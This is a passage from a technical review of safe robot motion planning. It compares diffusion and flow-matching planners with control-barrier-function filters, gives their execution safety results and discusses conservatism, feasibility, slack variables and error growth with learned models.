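The robot may also hit something between two waypoints. A straight line of length $d$ between two points on the edge of a round obstacle of radius $r$ cuts into it by about $d^2/(8r)$. With waypoints 0.6 m apart and a radius of 1 m, that is 4.5 cm. *SCOPE* (2026), a path planner for unknown spaces, proves safety only for motion that always stays inside the certified region. If a later step smooths the path, the planner has to check the smoothed path before the proof applies to it.

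Finally, the world may change after the planner has checked the plan. *ExecDiffuser* (2026), a driving planner, forecasts whether its plan will remain valid. Its rate of wrongly judging a plan valid was 2.70% overall and 5.14% at intersections with a blocked view.

### Generating one state at a time

SafeStreamingFlow, the planner of Jang and colleagues, deals with the first two problems by generating the plan in physical time. Each sampling step produces the next state of the robot instead of revising the whole plan. One control cycle has four parts:

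1. A flow model predicts the robot's next position and velocity from its current state, the elapsed time, the start and the goal.
2. A proportional–derivative (PD) controller turns this prediction into an input. It pushes in proportion to the gaps between the predicted and current position and between the predicted and current velocity.
3. A barrier filter changes the input as little as possible to make it safe.
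4. The robot applies the filtered input, and the next cycle starts from the measured state.

The planner can also run open loop, calculating each next state with a dynamics model instead of measuring it. After $H$ cycles, it has a complete plan that is consistent with the model.

The third part is a one-step safety filter, so SafeStreamingFlow belongs with the planners that filter only the next action. But its generator continues from the filtered state, so the rest of the plan accounts for each correction. Janner and colleagues avoided generating states in order because a good next state depends on later ones. Jang and colleagues rely on the goal and the elapsed time to supply the information about later states.

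In their first attempts, the network received the current velocity as an input. Such a network can predict the next position almost perfectly by extrapolating the robot's current motion, so its training error is low even though its predictions don't take the goal into account. Jang and colleagues therefore remove the velocity from the inputs to the part of the network that predicts position, and a second part then predicts the velocity. Over 1,000 closed-loop runs in the largest maze, without the safety filter, this raised the share of runs that reached the goal from 5.8% to 89.7%.

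Without random initial noise, the planner would always return the same plan for a given start and goal. A small random shift of the starting position restores some variety. In one example, 43 of 50 plans passed a block of wall on one side and 7 on the other.

The filter uses the discrete form of a high-order barrier, because the input first affects the position two steps ahead. Let

$$\psi_k = h(x_{k+1}) - (1-\gamma_1)\,h(x_k).$$

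The ordinary discrete barrier condition is $\psi_k \ge 0$. The filter imposes the same kind of condition on $\psi$ itself:

$$\psi_{k+1} \ge (1-\gamma_2)\,\psi_k .$$

In the maze, $\gamma_1 = 0.15$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.08$. If $h$ is 1 now and will be 0.9 at the next step, then $\psi_k = 0.05$, and the filter must keep $h$ at 0.811 or more at the step after that, whereas the ordinary condition would allow it to fall to 0.765.

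If $h$ and $\psi$ are non-negative at the start and the filter finds an input at every step, every later state is safe under the model. Jang and colleagues do not prove that the filter will always find one, a property called recursive feasibility. In the largest maze, the solver failed at about one step in 800, and a few closed-loop runs violated the constraint.

The method solves at most one optimisation problem per state, so at most $H$ per plan instead of $H \times K$. This reduces the time by less than a factor of $K$ because the other planners solve their problems in batches. In the largest maze, optimisation took 1.7 s per plan, compared with 9.1 s for SafeDiffuser. The streaming network was slower, at 1.8 s compared with 1.0 s, because it has to produce the states one after another.

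### Safe plans and unsafe runs on the hopper

The hopper experiment tested the gap between plans and execution most directly, because all the planners in it replanned after every action. Jang and colleagues ran each planner 100 times, for up to 1,000 steps per run, and counted a run as a violation if the torso rose above 1.5 m at any step.

| Planner | Every plan safe? | Runs with a violation | Score | Milliseconds per action |
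|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser with classifier guidance | No | 80% | 17.4 | 592 |
| SafeDiffuser | Yes | 85% | 16.6 | 1,012 |
| SafeFM | Yes | 60% | 25.6 | 818 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | Yes | 99% | 13.5 | 830 |
| SafeStreamingFlow | Yes | 0% | 51.4 | 7 |

All three planners with a barrier on every waypoint produced only safe plans, but the robot broke the limit in most of their runs. The paper's text gives a range of 46% to 85%, which does not match its table. SafeStreamingFlow was also the only planner in the table fast enough for this robot, which needs a new action every 8 ms.

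The percentages do not measure how far the torso rose above the limit. Over 1,000 steps, even rare violations affect most runs. If the steps were independent, a 0.46% chance of a violation per step would produce at least one violation in 99% of runs.

The planners also differed in what they corrected, not only when. SafeStreamingFlow's filter changes the torques, using a linear approximation of the simulator's own dynamics, whereas the barriers in the other planners change the planned states and use no dynamics model. If the robot applies the planned torques, as it does with Diffuser, lowering the planned torso height may not make the robot jump lower.

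The hopper test by Zhang and colleagues supports this explanation. In that test, an inverse model calculated the inputs from the corrected states, and SafeDiffuser removed most of the violation in execution. The two tests used different constraints, so they are not directly comparable, but a barrier on the plan can evidently help a lot when the inputs are calculated from the corrected states.

### Three results for the same planner

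SafeFlowMatcher's hopper results vary widely between papers. Yang and colleagues reported a score of 0.917 for their own planner. In the ASAP paper, Huang and colleagues reported a score of 0.39 for SafeFlowMatcher, with an average violation of 0.04. The table above lists a score of 13.5, which is 0.135 on the same scale, and violations in 99% of runs.

The two violation figures measure different things. For ASAP's comparison, Huang and colleagues measured how far the worst waypoint in each planned trajectory went beyond the limit, then averaged over the plans. Jang and colleagues counted runs in which the simulated robot itself crossed the limit. An average distance of 0.04 cannot be converted into a share of unsafe runs.

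The set-ups also differ, since Jang and colleagues' barrier combines height with upward speed, while ASAP's test limits only torso height. The two papers disagree about whether the plans themselves are safe, as Jang and colleagues found every SafeFlowMatcher plan safe. Different settings of SafeFlowMatcher's slack term could explain the disagreement.

The testers' unfamiliarity with SafeFlowMatcher is unlikely to explain its poor result in the streaming tests. All three people who wrote the SafeFlowMatcher paper are among the four who wrote the later SafeStreamingFlow paper, so they were testing their own method.

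### The maze, the warehouse and the racetrack

In the other tests, the planners that generate whole trajectories ran open loop. Each of their plans has a fixed start, goal and length, and Jang and colleagues argue that replanning partway through would give the networks a task they weren't trained for.

The table compares each planner with and without its barrier to show what the barrier contributed. The warehouse is a physics simulation of a wheeled robot moving among shelves, with two round zones it must not enter. Each cell gives the figure without the barrier first, then the figure with it, each from 100 runs.

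| Generator | Warehouse: runs with a violation | Warehouse: reached the goal safely | Largest maze: reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser / SafeDiffuser | 25% / 19% | 35% / 34% | 25% / 13% |
| Flow matching / SafeFM | 18% / 19% | 45% / 37% | 25% / 23% |
| FlowMatcher / SafeFlowMatcher | 13% / 11% | 37% / 38% | 28% / 24% |
| StreamingFlow / SafeStreamingFlow, open loop | 15% / 7% | 45% / 51% | 46% / 76% |
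| StreamingFlow / SafeStreamingFlow, closed loop | 17% / 1% | 41% / 51% | 43% / 88% |

Barriers on the waypoints made execution almost no safer. In the warehouse, the differences among the first three rows are small enough that they could be due to chance. In the maze, SafeDiffuser reached the goal in 69 runs but passed through an obstacle in 56 of them. Its barrier kept waypoints clear of each obstacle by about 5% of the obstacle's radius, roughly ten times SafeStreamingFlow's margin, so a thin margin does not explain the difference.

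The last two rows show the effect of feedback. In the open-loop runs, SafeStreamingFlow's filter acted on predicted states, and tracking errors still took the robot into the forbidden zones in 7% of the warehouse runs. In the closed-loop runs, the filter acted on measured states, and there was one violation. It happened after the 25.6 s plan had ended, while the PD controller was still driving the robot towards the goal.

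A* and RRT*, two classical planners that search a map, had no violations in the warehouse. RRT* reached the goal in 56% of runs and A* in 41%, so SafeStreamingFlow's advantage in the warehouse is over other generative planners.

Tracking error also caused violations with SafeStreamingFlow in F1TENTH, a simulator of small racing cars, where every planner ran open loop. On the Budapest track, which had one obstacle, the filter reduced the share of runs with violations from 97% to 20%. Every plan was safe and passed 6 to 12 cm outside the obstacle, but the car strayed about 17 cm from the plan. A larger margin might have prevented these violations. On the Catalunya track, the car had no violations with or without the filter, so we can learn little about the filter from that track.

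The other planners did worse. SafeDiffuser's car reached the goal in 79 of 100 runs on Budapest and violated the constraint in all 79. The plain flow model reached the goal in 47% of runs on Budapest and 68% on Catalunya. With a barrier on its waypoints, it never reached the goal, and some of the corrected plans no longer followed the track. SafeFM and SafeFlowMatcher had almost no violations, but that is not good evidence of safety because their cars never completed the route.

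### Adding dynamics and input limits to the plan

None of the whole-plan methods in these tests requires a plan to obey the robot's dynamics or input limits. Supporters of whole-plan constraints can therefore argue that adding these requirements is an alternative to filtering only the executed input. Jang and colleagues did not test SafeStreamingFlow against planners that impose them.

UniConFlow, by Yang, Dai and colleagues, is one such planner. Its plans contain both states and inputs, and it measures how far they are from obeying the dynamics model $F$:

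$$g = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\|x_{k+1} - F(x_k,u_k)\|^2 .$$

Random noise has a large $g$, and a plan that the modelled robot can follow exactly has $g = 0$. UniConFlow sets a ceiling on $g$ that starts above its initial value and falls to zero by the end of sampling, at $s = 1$. One ceiling that fits their definition is

$$\bar g(s) = \bar g(0)\,e^{-s/(1-s)} ,$$

which has dropped to 37% of its starting value at $s = 0.5$ and to about 0.01% at $s = 0.9$. Similar ceilings apply to violations of the state and input limits. A quadratic program finds the smallest correction that keeps the plan under all of them. Slack variables keep the program solvable, and the safety proof assumes that they stay bounded.

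Yang, Dai and colleagues first checked the planned positions and then simulated the model with the planned inputs. They tested a wheeled vehicle and a double pendulum.

| Task | Planner | Planned positions safe | Simulated motion safe | Error against the dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Flow matching, no barrier | 0% | 0% | 0.059 |
| Vehicle | SafeFlow | 100% | 0% | 0.115 |
| Vehicle | UniConFlow | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
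| Pendulum | Flow matching, no barrier | 73% | 61% | 0.255 |
| Pendulum | SafeFlow | 100% | 58% | 0.526 |
| Pendulum | UniConFlow | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |

SafeFlow's barrier made every planned position safe but roughly doubled the plan's deviation from the system's dynamics. The barrier moves the positions without adjusting the inputs, so the inputs match the positions less closely. On the pendulum, the simulated motion was slightly less safe with this barrier than with no barrier.

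UniConFlow's simulation uses the same model as its planner, so perfect results are expected if the planner satisfies its constraints. The perfect results it achieved show that rollouts are safe under an exact model, without disturbances or a real controller.

*SAD-Flower* (Huang, Lederer and colleagues, 2026) imposes the same three kinds of constraint. It uses barriers for the states and inputs, and a Lyapunov condition, which forces a non-negative error to shrink, for the dynamics. The planner leaves the first part of sampling unconstrained, then tightens the conditions without limit as $s$ approaches 1.

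The dynamics condition also prevents local traps, because a plan that obeys the dynamics cannot jump across an obstacle. The traps returned when Huang, Lederer and colleagues removed this condition.

Their theorem assumes that the quadratic program has a solution throughout the controlled part of sampling. They prove that the state and input barriers are compatible and that the dynamics condition can hold on its own, but they do not prove that all three can always hold together. They expect conflicts only in isolated cases and saw none in their tests.

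A conflict can be systematic, though. If a car is too close to a wall to stop, no plan that looks far enough ahead can be safe while obeying the dynamics and the braking limits. The theorem then implies that the program must fail at some point during sampling, whatever the initial noise. This failure is useful because it reveals the danger. A planner with barriers only on the waypoints would return a plan that stops in front of the wall, which the car could not follow.

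SAD-Flower's tests measured constraint violations and dynamics errors in the plans. The table gives averages over the plans, with inputs limited to between $-1$ and $1$.

| Robot | Planner | Height violation | Input violation | Dynamics error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Flow matching, no barrier | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 1.02 |
| Hopper | SafeDiffuser | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
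| Hopper | SAD-Flower | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Walker | Flow matching, no barrier | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 1.07 |
| Walker | SafeDiffuser | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Walker | SAD-Flower | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.89 |

SafeDiffuser's plans for these robots often required more torque than the motors could deliver, which is another reason a robot may fail to follow its plan. SAD-Flower removed that problem, though its reward was modestly lower than that of unconstrained flow matching.

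For the legged robots, the dynamics model is a neural network. Huang, Lederer and colleagues retrained the hopper's model on less and less data. With 1% of the data, the plans still satisfied every limit, and the dynamics error stayed at 0.01. With 0.1%, the average height violation rose to 0.07. The dynamics error was still only 0.02, but its formula includes the dynamics model. If the test used the learned model in that formula, a plan could have a low error even where the model mispredicts the robot's motion.

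### Changing the speed but keeping the path

PC-Diffuser, Ku and Lyu's driving planner, applies its barrier at each denoising step to a simulated car that follows the plan. The barrier can change the car's speed but not its steering, because a sideways correction may push the car into another lane.

Their barrier represents each vehicle as a line segment along its length with a safety distance around it. This fits a car more closely than a circle and rules out fewer safe positions. Let $b$ be the change in $h$ per metre that the car travels along its path. The planner chooses the speed $v$ closest to the planned one that satisfies

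$$b\,v \ge -\alpha(h), \qquad v \ge 0 .$$

When $h \ge 0$, a speed of zero always satisfies this condition, so Ku and Lyu conclude that the program always has a solution.

That proof holds only if the car can stop at once and the other vehicles stand still. To stop from 10 m/s within a 0.1 s step, a car would have to brake at 100 m/s², about ten times what ordinary tyres allow. Another vehicle can also drive into a stationary car. The condition is therefore more like the wall-distance barrier that failed for the braking car than a valid barrier.

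PC-Diffuser nevertheless has the best execution results of the three replies, and the only ones from a closed-loop simulation. The car carries out the start of each plan and then replans, while simulated traffic reacts to it. Since Ku and Lyu chose their 68 scenarios for the original planner's failures, almost any change had some chance of helping. But the other safety methods they tried still crashed in at least 74% of cases, so chance cannot explain much of the improvement. (The other methods' percentages fit 70 scenarios better than 68, so the sets may not match exactly.)

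| Version | Collision rate | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Full PC-Diffuser | 10.3% | 0.59 |
| Barrier covers all nearby vehicles | 11.8% | 0.47 |
| Correction only after denoising | 16.9% | 0.47 |
| No tracking controller or car dynamics | 21.3% | 0.30 |
| MPC with barrier conditions | 79.3% | 0.10 |

Removing the car's dynamics roughly doubled the collision rate. The MPC version also satisfies the dynamics but crashed almost eight times as often as PC-Diffuser, so dynamics alone were not enough. In one example, the MPC version avoided two oncoming cars by swerving into the opposite lane. Ku and Lyu attribute its failures to leaving the network's path.

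On the wider benchmark, PC-Diffuser raised the average driving score from 0.83 to 0.88, and on a harder selection from 0.69 to 0.78, so the car did not become safer merely by staying still. Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining collisions to simulated traffic that sometimes closes in on the car from all sides. A barrier that can only change the car's speed also rules out swerving, even when an adjacent lane is free. The planner produces only two plans per second, so at 10 m/s the car can travel 5 m before it responds to a vehicle that departs from its predicted path.

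## How strict can the constraints be before good plans, or all plans, are lost?

Papers use "conservatism" for four different losses. One is ruling out a safe swerve, as PC-Diffuser's barrier does. A method can avoid one of these losses and still suffer badly from another.

### Four meanings of conservatism

The certified set (the states that a method's safety proof covers) may be smaller than the safe set. For example, the emergency-braking barrier excludes states from which the car could still steer around the wall.

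A filter may also intervene earlier than necessary. With $\gamma = 0.2$, that barrier made the car brake at 6 m when 4 m would have been enough.

Linearisation causes another loss. Many planners replace a curved constraint with a straight-line approximation, and if the approximation is too strict, the correction pushes the plan further than necessary.

Finally, correcting a plan may move it away from the learned distribution. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) argues that safety layers that correct a diffusion model's output after it is generated distort the distribution of actions, so the robot does worse at its task.

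ASAP, the planner that can correct a plan made in a single sampling step, comes with a theorem of "zero conservatism". The theorem concerns only linearisation. If the network proposes a waypoint $\hat x$ and the planner shifts it by $u$, Huang and colleagues define the conservatism of that step as

$$C = h(\hat x + u) - \big(h(\hat x) + \nabla h(\hat x)\cdot u\big),$$

the true barrier value after the shift minus the linear estimate. They prove that $C$ is zero at every step when $h$ is the signed distance to the edge of the safe set and is differentiable at the proposed waypoint.

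A barrier other than the signed distance can move waypoints further than necessary. For example, suppose a round obstacle of radius 1 has the barrier $h = p^2 + q^2 - 1$. At a waypoint 0.5 from the centre, $h = -0.75$ and the gradient has length 1, so the program moves the waypoint outwards by 0.75, although the edge is only 0.5 away. A waypoint 0.1 from the centre moves by 4.95 and lands about four radii beyond the edge. The signed distance would put both waypoints exactly on the edge. For other convex barriers, Huang and colleagues show that the total error over $K$ sampling steps is at most $LU^2/(2K)$, where $L$ bounds the curvature of $h$ and $U$ bounds the correction per unit of sampling time.

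They state that their definition does not cover departure from the learned distribution. $C$ can therefore be zero at every waypoint of a plan that contains a local trap.

A constraint can also reduce performance without being conservative. When Huang and colleagues narrowed the joint limits of the block-stacking arm by 30% instead of 10%, ASAP still satisfied them, but its score fell from 1.75 to 1.10. They attribute the drop to the limits excluding motions the task requires. If the arm really has those limits, no safe planner can use those motions.

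### Merging constraints can close a gap

Robots usually have several constraints. GS-MPPI, which runs its safety filter inside every rollout, merges them into a single barrier with a soft minimum:

$$h_\rho(x) = -\frac{1}{\rho}\ln\sum_j e^{-\rho h_j(x)}.$$

A higher sharpness $\rho$ brings the soft minimum closer to the true minimum. The soft minimum never exceeds the lowest $h_j$, so any error makes the constraint more conservative.

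Coker and Cui, in *Exact-Safe MPPI* (October 2026), show that this caution can remove the only route to a goal. In their example, a robot has to pass between two obstacles. At the middle of the gap both barriers equal 0.396, so the robot would be safe there. With $\rho = 1.5$, however, the merged barrier is

$$h_\rho = 0.396 - \frac{\ln 2}{1.5} = 0.396 - 0.462 = -0.066.$$

The middle is the safest point in the gap, so the whole passage counts as unsafe.

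When $k$ barriers are tied for lowest, the soft minimum is at least $\ln k/\rho$ too low, but this loss almost disappears when one barrier is clearly the lowest. In the example, raising the second barrier by 2 would cut the loss from 0.462 to about 0.03. The certified set therefore shrinks most in narrow gaps and corners, where a robot has the least room.

Drawing more samples does not help. The filter acts at every step of every rollout, so a rollout that starts in the smaller certified set stays in it. More rollouts explore that set more thoroughly, but none of them reaches the safe states outside it. If the best safe route passes through those states, the planner has to take a worse one, however much computing power it has.

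Raising $\rho$ reopens the gap, but very high values cause numerical errors where barriers are nearly tied. In 400 runs per setting on a map with nine constraints, Coker and Cui recorded no safety violations at $\rho = 5$, 20 or 50, but 34 at 200 and 53 at 1,000.

Their alternative is to use the exact minimum, $h_{\min} = \min_j h_j$. This function has no gradient where two barriers tie, and enforcing only one of the tied barriers can violate the other. The filter therefore enforces every barrier whose value is within a tolerance $\delta$ of the lowest:

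$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{u,\,r}\quad & \tfrac12\|u-u_{\text{plan}}\|^2 + \tfrac{w}{2}\sum_j r_j^2\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \nabla h_j\cdot(f+gu)+\alpha(h_j)+r_j h_j\ge 0 \quad\text{whenever } h_j\le h_{\min}+\delta .
\end{aligned}$$

The slack variable $r_j$ can loosen a condition when the robot is away from the edge. On the edge, $h_j = 0$, so the slack term vanishes and the full condition applies. As in GS-MPPI, the same filter runs in the rollouts and on the robot.

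Coker and Cui prove that this filter keeps the robot in the certified set. The proof assumes that the filter acts continuously and that, at and around every state in the set, the program has a solution with bounded inputs and slack. So where two barriers reach zero together, some input must satisfy both conditions. The program contains no limits on the input. "Exact" also has a limited meaning, because the high-order barriers for a vehicle controlled through its acceleration may already certify less than the full safe set.

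The soft minimum closes a gap when the sharpness $\rho$ times the barrier value at the middle of the gap is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Simulations of a vehicle tested this condition across different gap widths and values of $\rho$, with 50 random seeds per setting.

| $\rho$ times barrier value at the middle | Runs with the soft minimum | Crossed the gap | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.693 | 1,050 | 0% | 99.6% |
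| 0.693 to 1 | 350 | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| 1 or more | 3,000 | 100% | 0% |

All 50 failures in the middle row come from one setting just above the threshold, where the gap was open but too narrow for random sampling to find. None of these runs, and none of the 550 with the exact minimum, violated a constraint.

The exact minimum does not solve every narrow passage. Coker and Cui left out the narrowest gap between round obstacles, where the vehicle crossed in 60% of runs with the exact filter but never reached its goal. The soft minimum excluded no goals on their nine-constraint map, so the tests do not show how often closed gaps matter in ordinary surroundings. The results on that map do support enforcing all nearly tied barriers, because the full filter had no violations, while a version that enforced only the lowest barrier had some and switched its inputs more abruptly.

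### Letting the decay rate vary

Barrier conditions along an MPC horizon can also remove every plan if the fixed decay rate $\gamma$ is too low. Zeng, Li and Sreenath (2021), in *Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, let the solver loosen the rate at each step of the plan:

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ \ge\ \omega_k\,(1-\gamma)\,h(x_k), \qquad \omega_k \ge 0 .$$

A cost of $P(\omega_k-1)^2$ discourages the optimizer from moving $\omega_k$ away from 1 unnecessarily. At $\omega_k = 1$ the relaxed constraint is the usual condition, and at $\omega_k = 0$ it only requires the next state to be safe. The right-hand side is never negative along a safe plan, so the relaxation cannot admit an unsafe state. For any value of $\gamma$, the program now has a solution whenever the same program with plain distance constraints does.

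Their test vehicle moved along a line towards a limit 2 m away. The controller set the jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, to at most 1 m/s³ in either direction, and planned eight steps of 0.1 s. They compared the variable rate with a fixed rate at every step and with a method that constrains only one state near the start of the plan. Jerk takes three steps to affect position in their formulation, so that method requires only $h(x_3) \ge (1-\gamma)^3 h(x_0)$.

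At $\gamma = 0.05$, only the variable-rate program stayed feasible, and the other two had no solution even at the start. (The starting state printed in the paper, at rest with an acceleration of 1 m/s², would satisfy all three programs. Starting at 1 m/s with no acceleration gives the reported result, so the printed state may be a mistake.) At $\gamma = 0.1$, 0.15 and 0.2, the single-constraint method found solutions for about 5 s and then became infeasible.

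Zeng and colleagues explain that a constraint so early in the plan does not restrict the vehicle enough. It applies only 0.3 s ahead, but with this jerk limit the vehicle needs a second just to cancel an acceleration of 1 m/s². The vehicle can therefore satisfy the constraint at every step while building up speed that it cannot lose in time. Using fewer constraints makes the program easier to solve now but can lead the vehicle to a state where the program has no solution.

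Zeng and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the variable rate resolves the trade-off between feasibility and safety. When the condition is too hard to meet, it relaxes into a plain distance constraint, which did not keep the braking car safe with a 1 s horizon. The paper also leaves recursive feasibility to future work.

### A bound on unnecessary interventions

A filter that always stops the robot is safe and useless. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, try to bound how often a filter overrides the planner without good reason. At each step, their filter does the following:

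1. It predicts the state that the planner's input would lead to.
2. It draws $M$ random input sequences from that state and simulates each one over the horizon.
3. If at least one stays safe, the robot applies the planner's input, and the filter stores the safest sequence as a backup.
4. If none stays safe, the robot applies the first input of the backup stored earlier. The filter shifts the rest forward by one step and adds an input at the end.

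For lasting safety, every sampled sequence must end in a terminal set, such as the states where the robot is at rest. When the sequence is shifted forward one step, the input appended to its end keeps the robot in that set, as in the shifting proof for MPC. The filter must also find a safe sequence at the first step, because until then it has no backup.

The theorem on restrictiveness uses two small probabilities, $\epsilon$ and $\beta$. If

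$$M \ \ge\ \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+1\right),$$

then an intervention implies, with confidence $1-\beta$, that a newly drawn sequence would be safe with probability at most $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 10^{-16}$, this requires 757 samples.

It works because, if more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of sequences were safe, the chance of drawing $M$ unsafe ones in a row would be below $(1-\epsilon)^M$, which is less than $e^{-\epsilon M}$. By this argument, 369 samples would already be enough for the same $\epsilon$ and $\beta$.

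The guarantee depends on which routes the filter samples. If all its samples go left around an obstacle and the only safe route is on the right, the filter can intervene at every step and still satisfy the theorem. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is therefore not an absolute measure of restrictiveness. To cover more routes, they use Stein variational MPC, which moves 12 candidate sequences towards safety while pushing them apart, then samples around each one. They compared it with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples around a single sequence.

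In one test with several round obstacles, Park and colleagues fixed a robot's speed and heading and counted the grid positions at which each filter intervened. They then drew 100,000 new sequences at each of these positions to measure how many were safe.

| $\epsilon$ | Samples | Interventions, Stein | Interventions, CEM | Highest safe share, Stein | Highest safe share, CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
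| 0.2 | 379 | 4,717 | 5,794 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 757 | 4,672 | 5,730 | 0.39% | 0.36% |
| 0.01 | 7,569 | 4,549 | 5,601 | 0.084% | 0.043% |

The CEM and Stein filters both stayed far below the bound, but the CEM filter intervened at about 1,000 more positions. Giving it twenty times as many samples reduced its interventions by only 3%, while switching to Stein sampling reduced them by 19%. In a full run, the robot got stuck with the CEM filter but reached its goal with the Stein filter.

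Park and colleagues also applied the filter to a learned controller for vehicles at a crossing without traffic lights. In 100 test cases each for three, four and five vehicles, the controller alone caused 4, 12 and 15 collisions. The filter prevented all of them but intervened in 8%, 21% and 38% of cases. With five vehicles, it therefore intervened in at least 23 cases that would have ended without a collision.

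### What it means for a program to be feasible

Huang and colleagues note that ASAP can always meet its constraint where the signed distance is differentiable, because it may move a waypoint any distance. They handle several separate obstacles by taking the exact minimum of the obstacles' signed distances, so each waypoint still has only one obstacle constraint.

A motor has limits, so the same word promises much more when the program chooses real inputs.

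| Program | What it may change | What a solution means |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of a generated plan | Each waypoint, by any amount | The waypoint can meet the constraint |
| One-step filter with input limits | The next input | The robot can meet the condition now |
| MPC | All inputs in the plan | A safe plan exists over the horizon |
| MPC with a terminal set | All inputs in the plan | Safe plans will also exist later, if the model is right |

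Some results on barrier filters also assume unlimited inputs. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that an optimization program with several barriers always has a solution if the inputs are unlimited and the barriers respond to them in linearly independent directions. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives an exact feasibility test for one quadratic barrier with unlimited inputs and warns that testing several barriers separately does not show that a robot can satisfy them together.

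Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, give an example where input limits make the constraints conflict. A drone must stay within 500 m of each of two fixed stations that are 200 m apart. It is 450 m from both and flying away at 20.45 m/s, with acceleration limited to 2 m/s² along each axis. To measure how close the constraints are to conflict, they find the allowed input that maximises the smallest margin across the barrier conditions. The maximised value, called the joint margin, is negative exactly when no allowed input satisfies all the conditions.

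At the start, the joint margin is 12 m/s². The ordinary filter lets the drone keep accelerating, and half a second later the margin is −0.19 m/s². Either constraint alone would still have a margin of between 0.15 and 0.34 m/s². To satisfy one constraint, the drone can brake and accelerate sideways towards that station. The other constraint requires sideways acceleration in the opposite direction, so only braking helps with both, and braking alone cannot satisfy them.

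One remedy is a controller that looks one step ahead. It tries nine inputs between the ordinary filter's choice and the input with the largest margin, then picks the one closest to the ordinary choice that keeps the margin at the next step above a threshold. In a simulated task with four drones, the ordinary filter had no feasible solution after about 32 s in all 20 runs. The new controller first changed the filter's command about 1.5 s before that point and completed all 20 runs. In an easier version of the task, it never changed the command. Looking one step ahead does not guarantee that a feasible solution will always exist, though it was enough in these runs.

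### What slack variables cost

Even a well-designed program can lose its solution in practice. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) gives the example of uncrewed boats that start too close together, or that wind and currents push towards each other. The usual remedy is a slack variable, which *V-OCBF* (2025) adds to a one-step filter as follows:

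$$\min_{u,\,r}\ \|u-u_{\text{plan}}\|^2+\lambda r^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h\cdot(f+gu)+\alpha(h)+r\ge 0 .$$

A large enough slack $r$ satisfies the constraint for any input, so the program always has a solution. A high penalty $\lambda$ keeps the slack as small as possible. But adding slack removes the safety guarantee, because a solution that uses it need not be a safe input, as *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out. In the V-OCBF experiments the slack stayed close to zero, which the V-OCBF paper attributes to training the barrier with the input limits taken into account.

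Designers also have to choose which constraints to relax. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) adds slack to the learned barrier conditions but not to the input limits. The robot may then come too close to an obstacle, but its commands stay within what the motors can deliver.

Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, calculate how much safety the slack gives up. With $\alpha(h) = c\,h$ and slack of at most $r_{\max}$, the condition becomes

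$$\dot h \ \ge\ -c\,h - r_{\max}.$$

A robot that starts with $h \ge -r_{\max}/c$ then continues to satisfy that bound. The invariant set contains the intended set and some states outside it.

To compensate for the slack, they build the barrier with a larger safety margin. Their robots cross at an intersection of corridors, where only one robot at a time may be inside a central zone. If safety requires a margin $d$ and the slack is at most $r_{\max}$, the program must use a margin $d_0$ with $d_0^2 \ge d^2 + r_{\max}/c$. Their simulation uses $c = 1.3$ and $d_0 = 4$ m. For robots of radius 1 m in corridors at right angles, safety requires a little over 1.4 m, so the extra margin covers slack of up to about 18 m²/s. This restores the guarantee, but robots have to wait outside a zone almost three times as wide as necessary.

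A higher penalty on slack reduces this cost only up to a point. Rostomyan and colleagues show that

$$r_{\max} \ \le\ \sqrt{r_{\text{brake}}^2 + \frac{2B}{\lambda}},$$

where $r_{\text{brake}}$ is the most slack that the robots need even under full braking, and $B$ is a constant that depends on the cost function. As $\lambda$ grows, the second term disappears and the first remains.

The exact-minimum filter and the variable decay rate multiply the slack by the barrier value instead of adding it. This lets the robot approach an obstacle faster than planned but never permits a negative $h$, so safety doesn't depend on the size of the slack. However, the program can still have no solution. A car that is already too close to a wall to stop will hit it with either kind of slack. With multiplied slack, the program has no solution by the time the car reaches the wall, while with added slack it still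 returns an input.

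## What can be guaranteed when the model is learned?

Most of the proofs so far assume that the dynamics model is exact. A learned model makes a small error at every step, and these errors build up over a long plan. ASAP's extra margin covers the error in a linear estimate of $h$, not the error in the robot's predicted motion.

### How the error grows along a plan

Let $\hat x_k$ be the predicted state after $k$ steps and $e_k$ its distance from the true state. Suppose that each prediction step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and that the dynamics multiply an existing error by at most $L$. Starting from an exact measurement,

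$$e_{k+1} \le L\,e_k + \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_k \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{k-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}.$$

The last form requires $L \ne 1$. At $L = 1$ the bound is $k\varepsilon$. The table gives the bound in metres for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ m.

| Step | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
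| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

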